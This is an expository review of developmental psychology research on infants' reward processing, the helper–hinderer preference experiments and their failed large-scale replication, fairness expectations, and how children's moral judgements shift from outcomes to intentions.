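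Babies of two to three months pass this test. At two months they typically remember for a day or two, and at three months for about a week. Babies who see the mobile swing regardless of what they do don't increase their kicking in the same way, so the link between the kick and its result matters, and excitement at seeing the mobile swing doesn't explain the kicking on its own.

### Six components of reward processing

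Clements, Ascunce and Nelson (2023), in *In Context*, divide reward processing into six components: association, discrimination, preference or valuation, effort, anticipation and response. They reviewed research on infants and treated familiar measures, such as which of two pictures a baby looks at longer, as measures of reward. They estimate that all six emerge between birth and six months.

The table gives a test for each component and the ages of babies who passed it in particular experiments. The abilities may begin earlier, so these ages are upper limits. They are separate from the estimates of Clements and colleagues.

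| Component | What it involves | A test of it | Age of babies who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Reacting to a reward when it comes | Relaxing and sucking after sugar | First hours |
| Discrimination | Telling one thing from another | Making different faces at sour and bitter | First hours |
| Association | Linking a cue or an act with what follows | Sucking at a stroke that precedes sugar | First two days |
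| Preference or valuation | Favouring one thing over another | Changing the rhythm of sucking to hear the mother | First three days |
| Effort | Working for a reward | Kicking to move a mobile | Two to three months |
| Anticipation | Getting ready for a reward | Looking to where the next picture will appear | Three and a half months |

The anticipation test comes from a 1988 experiment by Marshall Haith and colleagues. When pictures alternated regularly between left and right, babies of three and a half months often looked to the other side before the next picture appeared. They did so less often when the order was random.

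The later ages for effort and anticipation may reflect muscle control more than reward. A newborn who adjusts her sucking to hear her mother is already acting to get a reward, and a newborn who sucks when somebody strokes her forehead seems to expect sugar. Newborns control their mouths much better than their legs or eyes. If researchers tested effort only by button pressing, it would seem to start even later.

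In *Simulating interaction*, researchers showed young children two pictures on a screen and recorded which one each child looked at first. Looking first at one picture more often counts as a sign that the child wants it more, but children may also look first at whatever is brightest or moves most. To avoid relying on eye movements, *Social reward anticipation in infants as revealed by event-related potentials* (2022) used scalp electrodes to record brain activity in 20 babies aged six to ten months. The babies repeatedly saw one woman look towards the place where an animation was about to appear, and another woman look away from it. The electrodes recorded the babies' brain activity just before the reward came.

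Good tests are still scarce. Caitlin Clements says in the University of Notre Dame's *Psychologist awarded Young Investigator Grant to advance autism research in children* that researchers lack the tools to assess reward processing in autistic children under four or five. She has been developing two tests. One is a computerised game of peek-a-boo that measures the response to a reward, and the other measures effort with a button that releases musical bubbles when a child taps it. The order within the first six months will remain largely guesswork until somebody follows the same babies through all six components with comparable tests.

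### The reward circuit at one month

Two structures deep in the brain are central to reward in adults. The *ventral tegmental area* sends the chemical messenger dopamine to the *nucleus accumbens*, and this pathway helps drive wanting and learning. According to *The Developmental Origins of Opioid Use Disorder and Its Comorbidities*, both structures begin to appear in the first three months of pregnancy and continue maturing long after birth.

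In *Nucleus Accumbens and Ventral Tegmental Area Functional Connectivity*, Megan Hare and colleagues looked for the connection in living infants. They scanned 94 sleeping babies about a month old and measured whether activity in the two structures rose and fell together. On average it did, with an effect size of *d* = 0.44, meaning the average connection was a little under half as large as the typical spread between babies.

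The connection between the two areas was very weak. The average correlation was about 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement, and the standard deviation was 0.11. If the values followed a bell curve, about a third of the babies had a correlation of zero or below. Some of that spread must be measurement error, because the scans were short and the structures are tiny. The result is good evidence that the two areas are linked in one-month-olds as a group, though it is poor evidence about any single baby.

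Five months later, mothers filled in a questionnaire about what their babies enjoyed. Babies with a stronger connection at one month got less enjoyment from intense play, such as bouncing on a lap. A connection one standard deviation stronger went with an enjoyment score about a third of a standard deviation lower (β = −0.32). The strength of the connection had no detectable relation to enjoyment of quiet play, or to how cheerful the babies seemed to observers while playing with their mothers.

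Hare and colleagues had not predicted the direction of the link. They suggest that a well-connected circuit may process rewards efficiently, so that the baby needs less stimulation to feel pleasure, or that it may already dampen excitement. Either could be true, but the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain. The link also relies on mothers' reports, which were missing for 16 of the 94 babies.

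Hare and colleagues warn that nobody knows what this circuit does for behaviour in infancy, and that researchers should not assume it does what it does in adults. They think it may be more involved in excitement and emotional engagement at first, and in learning from reward later. In infant rats, a neighbouring dopamine pathway, to the amygdala, already works, since switching it on or off changes how much a pup approaches its caregiver, but that is a different pathway in a different species. Babies learn about sugar in the first two days of life, so some circuit for learned value must work by then, though the scans can't show that it is this one.

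### Two experiments on reward learning, and the doubts about them

In *Using pupil dilation, eye-blink rate, and the value of mother*, Tummeltshammer, Feldman and Amso (2018) used each baby's mother as the reward, because she is the person babies most associate with food, warmth and comfort. They showed seven-month-olds videos of a male stranger, a female stranger and the mother. A comparison series increased in visual interest instead, from a still image to a slow silent cartoon to a lively cartoon. They then paired the videos with arbitrary shapes, so that each shape signalled which video was coming.

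The babies learned best from the shape that predicted their mother. After learning, their pupils also showed a stronger anticipatory response to that shape. Babies' blink rates while watching their mothers before the training, a rough indicator of dopamine activity, predicted both effects. The cartoons help rule out the possibility that babies simply learn about anything eye-catching. They do less to rule out familiarity, since a baby has probably seen its mother's face more often than any other, and familiar things may be easier to learn about.

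Tummeltshammer and colleagues call this the first evidence of reward learning and transfer in human infants. That is hard to accept literally, because newborns had already learned to suck when their foreheads were stroked. The experiment still adds something, because the babies responded to the shape as a sign of their mother even though it had no natural connection with her.

Babies' choices are a stricter test of reward learning than their pupil responses. *Computational neurodevelopment* describes a game for babies of six to ten months in which looking to the left or right can make a cartoon appear. A cue on the screen is paired with the side where the cartoon appears. After a while, the cue changes and the cartoon moves to the other side. A baby who has learned from reward should at first look to the old side, find nothing, and switch. The researchers tested 55 babies, kept data from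 41, and fitted mathematical models of learning to the choices of those 41.

The published reviews disagree about whether the results show learning. One reviewer sees strong evidence of it, partly because the babies' pupil responses tracked the prediction errors that the model calculated. Another doubts that the babies learned, because the side each baby chose first became the rewarded side. A baby who already preferred looking left would be rewarded for doing so, and would keep looking left whether or not she learned anything.

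The babies adapted poorly to the switch, so it didn't settle the question. A third reviewer points out that even nine trials after the change, the more flexible group was still choosing at chance, and the other group hardly seemed to switch at all. The babies did well again when the original arrangement returned, perhaps because they had never stopped favouring the first side. The experiment is weak evidence that babies learn value at this age, and even weaker evidence that they can revise it. The simpler experiments with newborns and mobiles are more convincing.

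### Other abilities in the same months

**Statistical learning**, the ability to pick up which things tend to follow which, begins by two months of age. Natasha Kirkham and colleagues showed in 2002 that two-month-olds notice when a sequence of coloured shapes loses its regular order. In a 1996 experiment, Jenny Saffran and colleagues played eight-month-olds two minutes of speech made of nonsense words run together without pauses. The babies afterwards reacted differently to the "words" than to other strings of the same syllables, although the order of the syllables was the only clue to where one word ended.

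Some kinds of this learning appear later than others. *Different novelties revealed by infants' pupillary responses* cites research in which babies could not rapidly learn arbitrary pairings of sights and sounds until around 12 months, later than pairings that naturally belong together. The seven-month-olds who learned that a shape predicted their mother were younger than this, but they may have learned slowly, or learned faster because they cared about the result.

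**Keeping track of objects** develops during the first half-year. In 1987 Renée Baillargeon showed babies a screen that tilted backwards and seemed to pass through a box hidden behind it. Babies of four and a half months looked longer at this than at a screen that stopped when it reached the box, as if they expected the box to still be there. Critics replied that the babies may have preferred the screen's full swing because they had seen it before. A 2003 experiment by Scott Johnson and colleagues avoids that objection by measuring anticipation. When a ball rolled behind a screen, six-month-olds often looked ahead to where it would come out. Four-month-olds rarely did, unless they had first watched the ball roll with nothing in the way for two minutes.

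**Working memory**, which holds information in mind for a few seconds, improves quickly in the second half of the first year. In a standard test, the experimenter hides a toy in one place several times, then hides it in another while the baby watches. After a short wait, the baby is allowed to reach for it. Adele Diamond found that babies of seven and a half months reached for the wrong place after a wait of about two seconds, whereas 12-month-olds could manage waits of nearly ten. The ability to remember a single event for longer may develop later still. Brain scans of awake babies suggest that the hippocampus, which adults need for such memories, begins to store individual sights at around 12 months.

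**Goal attribution** means understanding an action by its purpose. In 1998, Amanda Woodward showed that six-month-olds who had repeatedly watched a hand reach for one of two toys were more surprised when it reached for the other toy than when it took a new path to the same one. *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants* claims an earlier start, based on an experiment in which 12 babies watched sensible and senseless actions. When the situation constrained what the person could do, ten babies' pupils widened at the senseless action, but only six babies' pupils widened at the sensible one (*d* = 0.89 for the difference in pupil size). Without the constraint, the babies did not distinguish between the two. The sample was small and only one of the two comparisons showed a difference, so goal attribution at four months is possible but not established. The earliest claims that babies prefer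 helpers to hinderers concern the same months, so it matters how much babies understand about goals by then.

### Do the timetables overlap?

Reward and preference develop largely over the same period as other cognitive capacities. Babies respond measurably to sweetness months before they look ahead for a hidden ball or remember where a toy went. But learned value develops alongside memory and statistical learning, and none of these experiments shows it developing before them.

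Anticipation and valuation can hardly work without perception and memory. A baby who gets excited at the sight of her bottle has to tell it from other objects and remember something of what followed it last time. *Social 'wanting' dysfunction in autism* describes the general process, in which a neutral thing gains value by predicting a reward and can trigger wanting only after that learning. In the mobile task, three-month-olds who return after a day kick hard for the mobile they trained with, but much less for one that looks clearly different. They have learned the value of a particular mobile, which requires telling it from others.

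To prefer its mother's voice, a baby must likewise tell it apart from other voices and remember it. The babies in DeCasper and Fifer's experiment had spent no more than about 12 hours with their mothers since birth, so they had probably learned the voice in the womb. *Environment and Brain Interactions* reports that fetuses recognise familiar sounds, including their parents' voices. This suggests that memory was working before the earliest measured preference for a voice. To react to sugar, a baby has to taste the difference but doesn't need to remember anything.

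It is harder to tell whether cognition in turn depends on value, and autism researchers disagree about a version of this question. *Reward processing differences in autism* (Unruh and Mosconi, 2026) describes the social motivation hypothesis, according to which autistic children find people less rewarding from early on, so they pay them less attention and have fewer chances to learn about them. On this view, a difference in value produces a difference in understanding, whereas cognitive theories put the difference in understanding first. Autistic toddlers turn less often to faces and to their own names as early as 12 months, but a child may look away because faces are unpredictable or make her anxious, rather than because they are unrewarding.

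Unruh and Mosconi also argue that cognition may influence reward processing. Children with autism, and babies who later receive the diagnosis, show early differences in telling sensations apart, anticipating events and generalising what they have learned, all of which reward processing needs. No study has yet followed all six components in autistic children from infancy, so nobody knows which differences appear first.

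Another difficulty is that most of the tests measure memory through motivation. A baby who remembers the mobile but no longer cares about it will not kick, and the experimenter will record that she has forgotten. A baby who doesn't want the hidden toy will not reach for it. Even looking times depend on babies finding new or surprising things interesting. A baby can hardly show memory on such tests without also showing some kind of value, so the tests will tend to put the two at similar ages even if they develop separately.

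Brain recordings can test cognition without requiring the baby to do anything. In 2009 Tuomas Teinonen and colleagues played streams of nonsense words to sleeping newborns and recorded their brain waves. The babies' brains responded differently to the first syllable of a word than to the later ones, though only the order of the syllables marked where a word began. The babies received no reward and made no choices. This is the clearest sign in early infancy of a cognitive ability working without any visible role for value, although the recordings cannot rule out that a sleeping baby finds some sounds more pleasant than others.

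## Do infants prefer those who help to those who hinder?

Whether babies judge how others treat each other is much harder to detect than whether they like sugar, because the baby only watches the interaction and gains nothing from it. In 2007, an experiment with wooden shapes on a toy hill seemed to show that six-month-olds prefer helpful characters. That is about the earliest age at which there is good evidence that babies understand an action by its goal. In 2025, a far larger experiment of the same design found no preference.

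### The hill experiment

Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom tested 12 babies of six months and 16 of ten months at Yale University. The babies watched a puppet show, which Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, describes in detail:

1. The Climber, a round block with large eyes, moves easily up a gentle slope. It then tries twice to climb a steeper one and slides back both times.
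2. In half of the shows, the Helper comes up from below on the third attempt and bumps the Climber to the top, where it bounces up and down.
3. In the other half, the Hinderer comes from above and bumps the Climber down, and it rolls end over end to the bottom.
4. The two shows alternate until the baby loses interest and looks for much less time than at first.
5. An experimenter offers the baby the Helper and the Hinderer, and the one it reaches for counts as its choice.

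All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the Helper. The Helper was a blue square for some babies and a yellow triangle for others, so a preference for one shape can't explain the result.

The babies might have preferred the Helper only because they liked upward movement. To check, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed new groups of babies one shape pushing an eyeless block up the hill and another pushing it down. The block never moved by itself. These babies chose the two shapes about equally often. In a third experiment, babies preferred the Helper to a neutral shape and the neutral shape to the Hinderer, which suggests that they liked the Helper and disliked the Hinderer.

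Another, less discussed test from 2007 bears directly on the order of development. Babies watched the Climber approach either the Helper or the Hinderer. Ten-month-olds looked longer when it approached the Hinderer, as if this surprised them, but six-month-olds did not. So the younger babies seemed to prefer the Helper themselves without yet expecting the Climber to.

In 2010 the same researchers reported an even earlier preference, at three months. Babies of that age reach poorly, so the researchers measured how long they looked at each shape. When shown the Helper and the Hinderer, the babies looked at the Helper for about 13 seconds and the Hinderer for 6. When shown a neutral shape and the Hinderer, they looked at the neutral shape for about 12 seconds and the Hinderer for 3. They showed no preference between the Helper and the neutral shape. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom concluded that babies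 dislike hinderers before they like helpers. If so, either babies understand goals earlier than most other tests suggest, or this kind of dislike doesn't require understanding goals.

The 2007 paper suggested that the capacity to evaluate others by their conduct may be "universal and unlearned", and in 2013 Hamlin argued for an "innate moral core". On this reading, babies have evolved to tell good company from bad, and later moral judgement builds on that ability.

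The results don't show that the preference is innate, universal or moral. Newborns can learn within two days of birth that a stroke on the forehead predicts sugar, so a six-month-old could have learned that being helped is pleasant. The babies all came from one American city. They might also prefer the Helper only because it seems more useful to have around.

### Helping or bouncing?

*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (Scarf, Imuta and colleagues, 2012) notes that the Climber collided with another shape in both shows, which babies might dislike, but bounced only in the show where it reached the top. If babies enjoyed the bouncing, they could come to like the Helper because it appeared alongside it.

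To test this, they first removed the bounce and let eight ten-month-olds choose between the Helper and a neutral shape. Seven chose the neutral shape, although the Helper had still pushed the Climber to the top. They then varied where the Climber bounced, with 16 babies in each of three groups. When it bounced at the top, 12 chose the Helper. When it bounced at the bottom, after the Hinderer had pushed it down, 12 chose the Hinderer. When it bounced in both places, eight chose the Helper and eight chose the Hinderer.

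The groups were small, and Scarf and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction. With the usual two-tailed test, 12 out of 16 is not significant (*p* = 0.08). Comparing two of the groups directly gives better evidence. Moving the bounce from the top to the bottom cut the number choosing the Helper from 12 to four, a difference unlikely to arise by chance.

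Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom replied that the new puppet show had obscured the Climber's goal. They had fixed the Climber's pupils in their own version so that it always gazed uphill. Scarf and colleagues had left the pupils loose, so gravity made the Climber look downhill much of the time. Their Climber also moved at a steady speed instead of struggling upwards and tumbling back, and it kept climbing between the Helper's bumps as if it needed no help. A baby who couldn't tell what the Climber wanted would have had no reason to see one shape as helpful, and might have chosen based on the bouncing instead.

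In 2015 Hamlin tested this reply on 98 babies aged six to 11 months. Some watched the two groups' original videos, and others watched new ones in which she varied the eyes and the bouncing but kept the Climber's struggling movements.

| Video | Climber gazes uphill | Climber bounces at the top | Babies who chose the Helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 2007 experiment | Yes | Yes | 20 of 24 |
| From Scarf and colleagues | No | Yes | 9 of 24 |
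| New, without bouncing | Yes | No | 19 of 25 |
| New, with loose pupils | No | Yes | 12 of 25 |

The babies preferred the Helper whenever the Climber gazed uphill, whether or not it bounced. When its gaze wandered, bouncing did not produce a preference. This is good evidence against the claim that bouncing alone explains the results. Hamlin also failed to reproduce the preference that Scarf and colleagues had found with the bounce at the top, even though she used their video.

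The comparison between the two new videos gave fairly weak evidence (*p* = 0.04), and the babies also spent longer watching the one with the uphill gaze. Hamlin found no sign that babies who watched longer were more likely to choose the Helper, but a modest link could easily go undetected in groups of 25.

If Hamlin's explanation is right, third-party evaluation depends on another cognitive capacity, the ability to infer goals. A push helps only if the Climber wants to go up, so the baby must work out the Climber's goal before it can evaluate the push. If Scarf and colleagues are right, the baby only needs to like bouncing and associate it with a shape, and the experiment shows nothing beyond learned value.

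### Mixed results from other laboratories

Hamlin and Wynn had meanwhile found the preference in other scenes. In one, a puppet struggled to open a box with a toy inside while a second puppet helped or a third slammed the lid. Three-quarters of nine-month-olds chose the Helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried to reproduce this and failed twice, once following the published method as closely as they could and once with slight changes.

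Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with older babies, using three-dimensional animations and detailed advice from Hamlin. Sixteen of the 32 babies reached for the Helper. This fits poorly with the original claim, because a preference that is nearly universal at six months should not disappear by 15 months.

Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian pooled the results of the experiments available by 2018 in a meta-analysis and estimated that about two in three infants and toddlers choose the character who behaves well. That is a real preference, but much weaker than the one found in 2007. A pooled estimate is also too high if laboratories publish only their striking results.

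### ManyBabies 4

To settle the matter, laboratories around the world ran the hill experiment together. ManyBabies, a network that runs infant experiments too large for one laboratory, lists Hamlin herself as the project's lead. The researchers registered their plans in advance, so they could not choose an analysis after seeing the results. They used videos instead of live puppets, which let every laboratory show the same events.

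Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported the results in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 babies, and the analysis included 567 of them, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. Some babies saw the social version, in which one character helped the Climber and another hindered it. The rest saw a nonsocial version, in which the characters pushed an inanimate object up or down.

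In the social version, 49.34% of the babies chose the Helper. In the nonsocial version, 55.85% chose the character that pushed upwards. Neither figure differed reliably from 50% or from the other. If the babies had cared about helping, the figure for the social version should have been higher.

The percentages correspond to 149 of 302 babies in the social version and 148 of 265 in the nonsocial one. If each baby's choice was independent of the others, the 95% confidence intervals are about 44% to 55% for the social version and just under 50% to 62% for the nonsocial one. The next table compares the social result with earlier ones, with intervals calculated on the same assumption.

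| Hill experiment | Age in months | Babies who chose the Helper | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007 | 6 and 10 | 26 of 28 (93%) | 77–99% |
| Hamlin, with the 2007 videos | 6–11 | 20 of 24 (83%) | 63–95% |
| Schlingloff and colleagues | 14–16 | 16 of 32 (50%) | 32–68% |
| ManyBabies 4, social version | 5.5–10.5 | 149 of 302 (49%) | 44–55% |

Schlingloff and colleagues' result was barely compatible with a true rate of two in three, but the ManyBabies 4 result is incompatible with that rate, at least for this procedure.

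Later in 2025, Lucca, Yuen, Wang and colleagues withdrew one exploratory finding in *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”*. They had reported that babies who watched until they lost interest were more likely to choose the Helper or the upward pusher (53.29%) than babies who did not (49.21%). But their analysis had coded the nonsocial version as 0 and the social version as 1, so the estimate described only the nonsocial version. After they recoded the versions as −0.5 and 0.5, so that the estimate covered both equally, the overall effect was no longer reliable (*b* = 0.20, 95% interval −0.25 to 0.63).

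The correction doesn't change the choice rates or the conclusions, but it removes one possible defence of the original finding, that babies who had watched enough to take in the events showed the preference.

### What the replication leaves open

Lucca and colleagues conclude, for the hill experiment only, that the effect is "weaker, absent, and/or develops later than previously estimated". Reinecke (2025), in *Are babies moral blank slates?*, says that the new study calls the original finding into question, but a failure to find a preference for one wooden shape over another is far from showing that babies are blank slates.

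The use of video could explain this result, since babies may care less about characters on a screen than about puppets in front of them. But that explanation would also have to account for Hamlin's 2015 experiments, which used video and still found clear preferences, in 20 of 24 babies and 19 of 25.

The researchers also excluded 451 of the babies they tested, or 44%. Exclusions are common in this work because babies cry or refuse to choose, and Hamlin excluded about a third of hers in 2015. The exclusions are unlikely to have turned a preference of 80% or 90% into an even split. Differences between cultures don't explain the result well either. If babies in some countries preferred helpers and babies elsewhere had no preference, the average would still be above 50%.

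A more promising possibility is that the preference shows up in other scenes or with other measures. In one scene that Hamlin and Wynn devised, a puppet drops its ball, and another puppet either rolls it back or runs off with it. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors* used a version of this scene and found that 11-month-olds looked longer at the helper. It notes Margoni and Surian's suggestion that the effect may be larger with the ball than with the hill or the box. It also suggests that looking may be "a more sensitive or less noisy measure" than reaching, in which each baby makes only one choice.

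That is reasonable, but looking is harder to interpret. A baby who reaches for a toy presumably wants it, whereas people stare at things they find horrible as well as things they like. The same babies also had difficulty evaluating characters who sometimes helped and sometimes hindered. This is not surprising at 11 months, but it suggests that whatever they had learned about the puppets was fragile.

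Brain recordings suggest that babies can tell helping from hindering, whichever they prefer. *Neural signatures to prosocial and antisocial interactions in young infants* used scalp electrodes and found different responses to the two kinds of scene. An early response was larger for helping, as was a later one that researchers link to evaluating what one sees. A response linked to attention was larger for hindering. Other recordings found no difference in the attention response but a difference in a social one, so the details are unsettled. A difference in brain activity also doesn't show that the baby registers one scene as better, because the scenes differ in movement and outcome too.

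These findings fit the possibility that babies represent one character as a helper and the other as a hinderer without preferring either, which the reaching test cannot detect. If babies reach for the two characters equally often, that is evidence against a preference, but only indirect evidence against their recognizing the difference.

### What babies expect of fairness

Researchers who study fairness ask a similar question with different scenes. In a typical experiment, a cartoon animal hands out strawberries or coloured disks to two others, sometimes equally and sometimes not. The researchers measure how long babies look at each outcome, assuming that babies look longer at what they did not expect.

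Surian, Parise and Geraci (2025), in *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants*, review this work and argue that babies may have a core concept of justice. In their account, justice is impartial, concerns what agents do to one another, creates obligations, and deals with conflicting claims. They find support for the first two features and initial support for the third, and they say the fourth needs more research.

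The evidence on impartiality is the most direct. Infants and toddlers look longer at unequal distributions than at equal ones, and they tend to reach for a fair distributor over an unfair one. Two findings count against the explanation that they just like symmetry. In some experiments, a screen lifted to reveal shares that nobody had handed out, and babies looked no longer at unequal shares than at equal ones. Babies also showed no preference for a character that placed items evenly in front of lifeless puppets.

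Some experiments tested whether babies respond to the outcome or to what the distributor was trying to do. In one, a distributor gave a strawberry to one animal, then tried and failed to give a second strawberry either to the same animal or to the other. Ten-month-olds looked longer when a third character then approached the distributor who had tried to be unfair. Two later experiments with failed attempts reported that babies preferred the distributor who had tried to be fair, at nine months and at four months.

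In another experiment, ten-month-olds seemed surprised when a character rewarded an unfair distributor, but only if that character had watched the distribution. This suggests they took into account what the character knew. If the finding is sound, infants combine evaluating conduct with understanding minds before their first birthday.

Infants also seem to link helping with fairness. Ten-month-olds expected a character to share fairly if they had seen it help, but not if they had seen it hinder. They must have distinguished helping from hindering and remembered who did which, so the experiment is some evidence that babies register the difference at an age when ManyBabies 4 found no preference in what they reached for.

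Surian and colleagues acknowledge that preferences and expectations differ from feelings of obligation. A baby may expect equal shares because it usually sees equal shares, just as it expects a dropped spoon to fall without thinking that the spoon ought to. Longer looking at an unequal share therefore can't by itself show that the baby thinks the distributor did wrong, although reaching for the fair distributor suggests more than surprise.

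The age at which these expectations begin is also uncertain. In 2017 Talee Ziv and Jessica Sommerville tested 150 babies between six and 15 months old with equal shares (two each) or unequal ones (three and one). Babies began to look longer at the unequal shares between six and 12 months, and around that time those who had begun to share were more likely to do so. This suggests that experience matters, although babies who share early may be more advanced in general. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the report of a fairness preference at four months, but the two studies used different scenes and measures, so they may not have dated the same ability.

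Most of the fairness experiments, like the early hill experiments, are small and come from single laboratories. Compatible results from several groups are encouraging, but a meta-analysis also supported the hill preference before a large replication failed to find it. Until a test on the scale of ManyBabies 4 checks the central fairness findings, it would be unwise to give an exact age at which infants become sensitive to fairness.

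### Could general learning produce the preference?

Even if babies do prefer helpers under some conditions, they might not have a moral core. Benton and Lapan (2021), in *Moral masters or moral apprentices?*, propose that the preference can just as easily come from general associative learning, the kind that links a stroke on the forehead with sugar. They built this idea into a connectionist model, a small artificial neural network.

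Their network had only a general way of learning associations that was sensitive to what agents do, and no innate moral principles. It reproduced the pattern of results from the hill experiment and several later experiments by Hamlin and her colleagues.

A few lines of arithmetic, much simpler than Benton and Lapan's network, show how learning of this kind can work. Let *V* be the value that a baby attaches to a character, starting at 0. After each show, *V* changes according to how pleasant the ending was, *r*:

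new *V* = old *V* + 0.2 × (*r* − old *V*)

The part in brackets is the reward prediction error. Let *r* be 1 when the Climber bounces at the top and −1 when it rolls to the bottom. After five shows of each kind, the Helper's value is about 0.67 and the Hinderer's is about −0.67. If the chance of choosing the Helper is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>), where *d* is the difference between the two values, then 79% of babies will choose the Helper over the Hinderer. With the same rule, 66% will choose the Helper over a neutral shape with a value of 0, and 66% will choose the neutral shape over the Hinderer. The model reproduces the order of preference found in 2007 without representing helping.

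But the calculation assumes that the baby finds one ending pleasant and the other not. The baby might enjoy the first ending because of the bouncing, in which case it is not evaluating conduct. Or it might enjoy the ending because the Climber got what it wanted. Then the baby does respond to somebody else's success, but we still have to explain why that success has value for it. General learning can explain how a character gains value from an event, but only if the event already has value for the baby.

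Benton and Lapan's network also reproduced a result that the simple formula can't. In 2011, Hamlin and colleagues reported that eight-month-olds preferred a puppet that helped a kind puppet to one that hindered it, but preferred a puppet that hindered an unkind puppet to one that helped it. A fixed score for helping can't produce both preferences, because any score that produces one would reverse the other. The learner has to respond to the combination of the act and its target. A network with a layer of units between its input and its output can learn such combinations, so even this pattern doesn't require an innate rule about who deserves help.

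A model that reproduces a result shows only that babies *could* reach it by general learning. This model was also designed to explain a strong preference for helpers, and ManyBabies 4 found none. If the preference in the hill experiment is not real, a network that produces it is a poor model of babies. Learned associations could still explain any preference that proves reliable.

*Moral somatic marker* (2026) proposes that babies choose between helpers and hinderers by sensing their own bodily responses. Damasio holds that adults make choices partly in this way. The paper was one of 30 commentaries on a theory that babies represent social relationships, and so far its idea is a proposal for research rather than a finding. If it is right, feeling is involved in third-party evaluation from the start, whereas Benton and Lapan's network makes such evaluations without feeling.

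Results that depend on infants' understanding are harder to explain by simple association. In four experiments reported in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023), infants and toddlers evaluated two helpers differently, in line with their developing grasp of how means serve ends. This suggests that children's view of who is helping changes as they get better at understanding what somebody is trying to do. But an associative learner could show the same change if it picked up the relevant cues with age, so the result does not rule out Benton and Lapan's account.

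A better test would use a kind of help that babies have never encountered, in a scene where the goal is obvious but nothing bounces, collides or moves in a familiar way. If babies have an innate moral core, they should prefer the helper as soon as they grasp the goal. If they rely on learned associations, they should need experience of that kind of help first, unless they have already learned something as general as "getting what one wants is good". Researchers first need a scene in which babies reliably prefer helpers, and the ball scene looks like the best candidate.

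## Which moral judgements wait for other abilities?

Children can't make explicit evaluative judgements until they have language and some reasoning, but psychologists disagree about how much else they need first. Children make their first such judgements by about three, yet for several years afterwards many of them blame people for accidents. These children may not yet think that intentions matter, or they may think so but be unable to work out what somebody intended or keep it in mind while looking at the damage.

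### Piaget and Kohlberg

In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget told children pairs of stories and asked which character was naughtier. In one pair, a well-meaning child accidentally breaks 15 cups, and another child breaks one cup while misbehaving. According to *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*, children of six or seven chose the child who broke 15 cups, while older children chose the one who was misbehaving. Later papers differ on when Piaget thought this change came. *The ABC of moral development* (Govrin, 2014) puts it at about seven, and *The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew, 2016) puts it at about ten.

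Piaget explained the change by children's relations with other people. Small children take their rules from adults. For them, the plainest sign that an act was wrong is punishment, which usually follows damage, so they judge acts by the damage done. Later, by cooperating with other children, they come to see rules as agreements between equals. This requires taking another person's point of view, which draws their attention to why people act as they do. Piaget thought the change was part of a general shift from concrete, self-centred thinking to abstract thinking.

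The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended the theory to adolescents and adults. In his best-known story, a man called Heinz steals a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife. Kohlberg asked people whether Heinz should have done it and scored their reasons rather than their verdict. A child who says Heinz will go to prison reaches only the lowest stage, while someone who weighs a right to life against a right to property reaches a much higher one. On this view, moral judgement follows the growth of reasoning. But the scoring partly guarantees that result, because a child who can see that something is wrong but can't explain why gets a low score.

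### Moral rules and conventions

Piaget and Kohlberg believed that young children confuse morality with convention. Elliot Turiel tested this by asking whether an act would still be wrong if no rule forbade it. Wearing pyjamas to school is wrong only because of a rule, but hitting is wrong anyway. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026) report in *Moral Development* that three- and four-year-olds typically say hitting would be wrong even if no rule forbade it and adults allowed it. They often explain that hitting hurts.

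This is strong evidence against the view that young children equate wrongness with disobedience, since a child who did so would change her answer when the rule was removed. But it doesn't show that moral judgement develops before reasoning, because to answer Turiel's question a child has to imagine a school with different rules and work out what would follow.

### From outcomes to intentions

In *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) tested 293 children aged four to eight at the Museum of Science in Boston. Each child heard one story about an accident and one about a failed attempt to do harm. In one accident story, a boy throws a ball towards the bin where it belongs, but hits and breaks his mother's mirror. In one story about a failed attempt, another boy throws a ball at the mirror to break it, but the ball lands in the bin.

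After each story, the experimenter asked whether the boy had wanted to break the mirror and whether he had broken it. If the child got either answer wrong, the researchers discarded her judgements of that story. The experimenter also asked whether the boy was "bad, naughty" and whether he should be punished. The table uses only the first such judgement each child made, so that earlier answers could not influence it.

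| Story | Children who called the character naughty | Children who favoured punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Accident: harm without bad intent | 34% | 53% |
| Failed attempt: bad intent without harm | 77% | 56% |

From age five, the children, like adults, gave more weight to intentions when judging naughtiness and more to outcomes when judging punishment. This difference grew until age eight. The four-year-olds did not show it.

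When judging the first story, older children were less likely to condemn accidental harm (*r* = −0.40), but about 70% of children at every age condemned the failed attempt. So even four-year-olds don't judge by outcome alone, but children become more willing to excuse accidental harm as they get older.

The pattern reversed for the second story, where age made a large difference to judgements of attempts (*r* = 0.43) and no reliable difference to judgements of accidents. Cushman and colleagues suggest that judging a story about a broken mirror first leads young children to look for damage in the next story, where there is none. This explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results.

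Their main proposal is that young children react separately to bad outcomes and to recognisably bad acts, such as pushing. Neither reaction gives them a reason to excuse an accident. Between about four and six, children acquire a new concept of wrongness based on the state of mind behind an act. This concept first changes whom they call naughty, and that change then limits whom they want to punish.

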